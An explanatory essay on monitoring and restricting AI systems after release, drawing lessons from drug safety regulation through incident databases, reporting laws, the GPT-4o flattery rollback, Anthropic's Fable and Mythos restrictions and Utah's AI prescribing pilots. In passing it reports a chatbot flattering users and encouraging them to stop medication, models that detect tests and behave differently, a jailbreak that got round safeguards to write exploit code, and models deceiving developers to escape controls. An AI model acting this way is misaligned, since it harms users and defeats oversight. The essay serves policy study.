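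Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the DMV data never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The AIID series also seems to have included some crashes that the DMV collisions would not cover, either because they happened outside California or because they involved Tesla's driver-assistance system. The comparison is good evidence that news stories are a poor guide to how often driverless cars collide, though they may still be a good record of the worst crashes.

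Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not rising danger, accounts for the incidents. The evidence is weaker than their paper suggests, because chance could easily explain the decline (P = 0.27).

The paper argues that experts should make the final judgement, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, the researchers read the AIID reports and identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These events changed the amount of driverless driving, and the paper acknowledges that they were not changes in the danger per mile. No independent panel tried the method.

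Exposure to deepfakes is harder to measure because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. The team estimated it from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, giving older bookmarks less weight. It estimated publicity from Google searches for "deepfake". After these adjustments, the 296 incidents showed a jump in March 2022 that lasted all 43 months through September 2025. The unadjusted counts did not surge until 2023.

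The jump persisted when the team varied its statistical settings, but the adjustments are doubtful. Bookmarks measure programmers' interest, not the number of fakes. People may also search for deepfakes because the harm is growing, in which case adjusting for searches removes part of the real increase. The team also used judgement in choosing the final label. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 was endemic and mitigated, but the team called it unmitigated because it saw no evidence that any outside intervention had reduced the risk structurally.

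### Reports from users

People who use an AI system can report problems that never reach a newspaper. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such reports about a particular system, analysing them together and deciding in advance what pattern would lead to action. Its main model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which US authorities use to look for harms reported unusually often after a vaccine. Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

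Analysing reports together matters because a company can answer every complaint and still miss the pattern. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the database. Academic researchers have found such patterns, so the data were good enough to reveal them.

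Without a formal reporting system, users complain on social media, where popularity determines which problems get noticed. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking medication, and OpenAI reversed the update within about a week. The fault affected many kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts brought no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Reddit shows individual stories without making a pattern visible, though they accept that the problem was also harder to fix.

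A formal reporting system would still miss harms that users don't recognise. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. A rejected loan applicant may not know that an algorithm treated similar people better. Dai and colleagues discuss a method for finding groups that report such harm unusually often, but it relies on an assumed limit on how much more readily some groups report than others.

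Organisations that buy AI systems may be well placed to collect reports. One of the paper's examples is a hospital system whose clinicians comment on software that writes notes of their appointments. The hospital system can count the notes as well as the complaints, so it could calculate the rate of complaints per note. It can also take the results to the software's maker.

### Usage logs

A provider's logs are the closest equivalent of patient records, and they include the many conversations in which nothing went wrong. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Clio groups similar conversations without using categories fixed in advance, then has Claude label the groups, which can reveal uses nobody at the company had thought to look for. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers also run automated filters during conversations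 and slower checks afterwards. These checks miss a lot. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Chat logs don't include what happened to the person afterwards, which is the part of a patient record that matters most for measuring harm. A log may show that the system advised a user to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the user followed the advice or became ill. A company could therefore count how often its system gives dangerous advice without knowing how many people the advice harmed.

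Linking logs to health records would raise serious privacy problems and would not remove confounding. People in distress may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy users could have worse mental health even if the chatbot had no effect. Outsiders can't easily check a provider's analysis, and the provider has a commercial interest in the result, as Merck did when it analysed its own trials. A shared query system like the FDA's Sentinel could partly solve these problems.

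### Tests after release

Testing a released system doesn't depend on who chooses to report, because the testers decide what to try and record every result. If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 10,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At 100 million conversations a month, that would be 30,000 failures. This limit holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. When testers deliberately try to provoke failures (red-teaming), the failure rate will usually be higher than ordinary users experience.

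LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models' answers, ranks the models by visitors' votes, which do not measure harm. Dai and colleagues point out that a ranking is not designed to identify particular faults. It may also reward answers that people like but that are bad for them. The nearest equivalent of a randomised trial is to assign users at random to two versions of a system and compare their outcomes. Normally only the provider can do this.

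### What companies must report by law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both require companies to report certain incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for each.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Formally, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |
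| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones | Serious incidents | The AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |

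The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and most of their providers' duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in force. The amended Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly.

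California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from theft of, tampering with, or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident is reportable before anyone is harmed. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

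The FDA's 15-day rule for drug makers is much broader, because it covers any serious and unexpected harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking a vital medicine would probably not meet California's definition, even if the person died. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had made a broader case for reporting the harms of AI in use. They argued that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems this reporting revealed without new powers over AI.

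### Do incidents lead to reports?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to test whether real incidents set off duties like these. They began with 1,365 AIID records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse and other cases they considered irrelevant, which left 480. They then looked for signs that companies had met nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. For this they used automated keyword searches and data such as how each incident came to light.

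For 77.1% of incidents, the paper found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires. Among incidents it judged serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities. The paper calls these cases non-compliant, but this does not establish that anyone broke the law. Article 73 did not apply before August 2026 at the earliest, so most of the incidents predate it. Companies can also report to a regulator without journalists hearing of it.

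Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders discovered. They caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that they judged compliance with the rule partly by how an incident was detected, so some of the difference is built into the method.

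AIID depends on public reports, so it will seldom include a fault that a company found and fixed quietly. The finding that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents therefore does not mean that companies rarely find their own problems. Regulators could measure this better from the confidential reports they receive, provided they also learn how many people use each system.

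## Changing the limits on AI systems after release

When an AI system already in use turns out to have a fault, the company offering it can withdraw it or change its deployment limits, the rules on who may use the system, for what, and under which safeguards. Governments can sometimes also force a change. Well-documented cases include OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update, Anthropic's changes to the limits on its strongest models, and a trial of AI prescribing in Utah.

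### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version had done well on the company's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, but that none of the launch tests measured flattery. The small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

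The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same ratings as one of their measures. A model trained on these ratings will probably score well on them, whether or not its answers are good for people.

OpenAI had a written rule against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that an entire section of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, covers the subject. But the company had not turned that section into a test that updates had to pass.

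Users' complaints were soon widespread, according to VentureBeat (2025). After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, bringing the length of the whole episode to five days.

That is much faster than any drug withdrawal, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 acted on harmful advice that week, that was 5,000 people. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so outsiders who saw odd behaviour had no release date to connect it with.

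OpenAI has since promised to announce updates, including subtle ones, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even if the A/B tests look good. It did not say how much unease among testers would be enough to block a launch.

### Fable and Mythos

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic vets them and by default keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

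Anthropic's conditions on who can use Mythos are much like a restricted-use programme for a drug. But the FDA imposes and enforces drug programmes, whereas Anthropic sells Mythos, wrote the conditions itself and decides who meets them. Fable's safeguards work at the point of use, like the checks before a natalizumab infusion. Small AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and a less capable model answers any that look dangerous.

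The limits on these models have changed several times since the first versions came out in June.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models for all users after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
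| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology block |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replace the earlier versions as the newest models |

The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

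Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that at least eight other models, most of them its own older ones, could write the same exploit code. FDA officials reasoned similarly in 2005 about the heart risk that painkillers shared. But Anthropic ran the model comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot weigh the government's evidence against Anthropic's.

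The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that government researchers tested the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong". Christopher Padilla, a former US export official quoted by CyberScoop, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

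Anthropic started with a strict limit on biology requests and loosened it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the broad block let people use the model for other purposes while researchers refined the classifier. Two months after launch, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could then help with most questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but not with virology or toxicology research. This review was quick compared with the FDA's review of clozapine, which took 35 years to end compulsory blood monitoring.

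The 85% figure measures how much less often Fable turns users away, but not how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" catches them. A later figure has the same limitation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

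### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

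Even if the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the upper bound falls to 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but it would be poor evidence for a dangerous drug. The review also catches only prescriptions that a doctor would not have written, so side effects that appear weeks later need a separate check.

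An earlier Utah pilot covers riskier medicines and requires more review. It lets AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. That is an average of six or seven patients per drug, so even if doctors found no problems, the reviews would reveal little about any particular medicine. Patients renewing a prescription have taken the drug before, though, so unexpected harm is less likely.

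Utah's stages have an advantage over OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions because everyone knew before the first patient when supervision would change. But a patient count alone is a weak reason to relax supervision. The rule should also state how many errors would require a physician to continue approving every prescription.

### The argument over the comparison with medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, which led to the 1938 law on drug safety. *Certified Safe* (2024) suggests that AI may now be where drugs were just before that disaster. It proposes requiring companies to get a regulator's permission both to train and to release the largest models. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment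 to show that the model met each one. A model that passed would receive a card stating the legal conditions of use and the safety measures required afterwards.

The scheme borrows more from aircraft certification than from drug approval. Its supporters can point out that few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few to examine. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges how hard it would be to write a complete list of requirements and find reliable experiments to test them. For example, a regulator relying on OpenAI's own tests would have approved the GPT-4o update, since none of them measured flattery.

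Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* for more attention to AI in use and looks for lessons in drug safety monitoring, among other fields. The main legal thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model, but a model can become more capable afterwards if it reasons for longer or gains access to tools. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI in use and finds that major providers already have the underlying technology for 15, though regulators could not necessarily rely on it. A second person checked seven of Ansari's ratings and agreed with five.

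None of the 20 methods was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Users who can fine-tune a model (train it further) can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the platform that hosts it may remain in place.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about relying on test results. The FDA already regulates medical devices that use AI, and had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. Rost rates accountability for these devices as strong, because reviewers can still assess the mostly narrow systems and the agency can order recalls. The most capable general models are harder to assess because some can detect a test and behave differently during it, which a drug cannot do. If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, publishing more test results will not expose the problem.

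Rost's comparison of institutions cannot show that greater capability weakens oversight, because voluntary commitments govern the most capable models and might work badly for any technology. The argument about hidden behaviour is also a stronger objection to tests before release than to field data, because samples of real conversations record what a model did in ordinary use.

### Where AI differs from a drug

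A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw it from everyone in hours or days. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it), people can keep copies indefinitely. Unlike patients' remaining supplies of a withdrawn drug, these copies never run out. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service.

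Acting early carries less risk with hosted models because providers can reverse a limit quickly. The FDA kept its restrictions on rosiglitazone for more than three years before lifting most of them, whereas Fable 5 returned after 19 days. A provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a drug regulator would need, as long as it lifts limits that turn out to be unnecessary as quickly as it imposes them.

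Evidence about AI systems also goes out of date faster than evidence about drugs. Merck sold the same molecule for five years, so a trial finished in 2000 still applied to the tablets people took in 2004. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A safety result for one version may not hold for the next, and pooling results across versions could hide a harmful version among harmless ones. The FDA partly addresses this problem for AI devices with predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get planned changes and the checks on them approved in advance. These plans are less useful against side effects that nobody foresaw, as with GPT-4o.

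Some harms from AI depend on people trying to cause them. One published jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, can quickly make a rare failure common, whereas no one could publish a trick that made Vioxx more dangerous to other patients. A low rate of past harm from an AI system is therefore little reassurance. The rule of three does not help either, because attackers search for the requests that work. Anthropic and its partners are developing a scale that fits this risk better. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and obtain.

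AI has no standard dose, since one person may ask a chatbot a single question while another talks to it for hours every day. The right comparator is also unclear, as it was in the Vioxx trials. Researchers could compare a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor's, a search engine's or no advice, and each choice would give a different excess risk. For an update, the previous version is an obvious comparator, and the provider can give both versions the same questions.

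### Lessons that still apply

These differences affect how fast a provider can act and how long its evidence stays valid, but several lessons from medicines still apply. One is to decide in advance which findings will trigger action. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts when it already had a finished update and encouraging user ratings, which is when a company is most tempted to explain doubts away.

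Graded responses are also easier for software than for drugs. OpenAI could change the system prompt within hours and restore the old version the next day. Anthropic can block one kind of request and leave the rest alone. The export order, by contrast, was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, much as revoking a drug's approval cuts off all patients.

With a deadline, a party that benefits from delay cannot keep prolonging a dispute. Merck and the FDA spent 14 months negotiating the Vioxx label. The deadline should also bind the authority imposing a limit, and the authority should state the test that must be met. Anthropic could not know at first what it had to prove about Fable 5 because it lacked details of the government's concern.

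### Access for outside evaluators

AI companies control their tests and usage logs much as Merck controlled its trial data, but in late 2026 two of them gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

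OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Some redactions are reasonable, such as those that protect users' privacy or hide the details of an attack. But the dispute over VIGOR, which was about only three heart attacks, shows that removing a few numbers can change what readers conclude. Evaluators should at least mark each redaction and say whether it affects their findings. Ideally a regulator would see the full report. Delays need a fixed maximum, because a warning about a model may be useless once the next version has replaced it.

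Giving evaluators access to data doesn't ensure that the people who judge a model's harm are separate from those who release it. The evaluators can publish criticism, but these agreements don't let them restrict a model. The FDA's Office of Drug Safety was in a similar position. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for authorities that can penalise a bank.

A company could go further by letting a safety team that does not answer to the product's managers impose a temporary limit, and by publishing its response to every recommendation. Evaluators who judge harm after release also need usage logs and incident reports, because they cannot tell from a model's abilities alone what is happening to its users.

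### A worked revision rule

Suppose a chatbot has 500,000 conversations a week about prescribed medicines. In one in 1,000 of them, it wrongly tells the user to stop taking a medicine. The provider has just released an update and wants to know within days if it has doubled that rate. It adopts this rule in advance:

| Part of the rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Reviewers find at least 33 dangerous answers in a random weekly sample of 20,000 conversations, where they would expect 20 |
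| Interim limit | The previous version handles all conversations about medicines |
| Confirming test | Both versions answer the same 40,000 questions, and reviewers count the dangerous answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Deadline | The provider decides within 14 days |

If the new version does worse in the test, the previous one stays in place until the provider fixes the fault. If both versions give dangerous answers at the old rate, the alarm was false and the new version returns. If both do worse than before, users are probably asking harder questions, and the chatbot should refer them to a doctor or pharmacist until the provider finds a better solution. An unfinished test counts against the new version, so the provider gains nothing by delaying the test.

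The test is large enough to have about a 95% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of dangerous answers, at the usual 5% significance level. If the update has doubled the rate, reviewers should find about 80 dangerous answers from the new version and 40 from the old one.

The trigger has to be stricter than that because the provider looks at new data every week, and a 5% chance of a false alarm each week would mean two or three a year. The table shows three possible triggers. It assumes that the update also cut the share of poor but harmless answers from 10% to 8%, so two weeks on the old version would mean 20,000 more poor answers.

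| Trigger | False alarms | Extra poor answers a year from false alarms | Chance of catching a doubled rate in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About one a year | 23,000 | 96% |
| 33 | One every 4 years | 5,000 | 88% |
| 36 | One every 24 years | 800 | 76% |

Each week that a doubled rate goes unnoticed adds 500 dangerous answers. Raising the trigger from 30 to 33 prevents about 18,000 poor answers a year but allows about 40 more dangerous answers each time the rate really doubles. Raising it again to 36 prevents only about 4,000 more poor answers and adds about 95 dangerous ones. If the rate really doubles once a year and a dangerous answer is as bad as 100 poor ones, 33 is the best of the three triggers.

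A stricter interim limit would do much more harm if the alarm turned out to be false. If the chatbot refused all questions about medicines for two weeks, it would leave a million conversations without an answer to prevent about 1,000 dangerous ones. Some of the users it refused might have learned that a symptom needed urgent treatment.

False alarms also add up when a provider watches for many harms. If it tracked 50 kinds of dangerous answer separately, each at the same rate and with the same trigger of 33, it would have about 12 false alarms a year. It could raise the trigger for the less serious harms, or check a second sample before imposing any limit, but either choice would let some real problems last longer.
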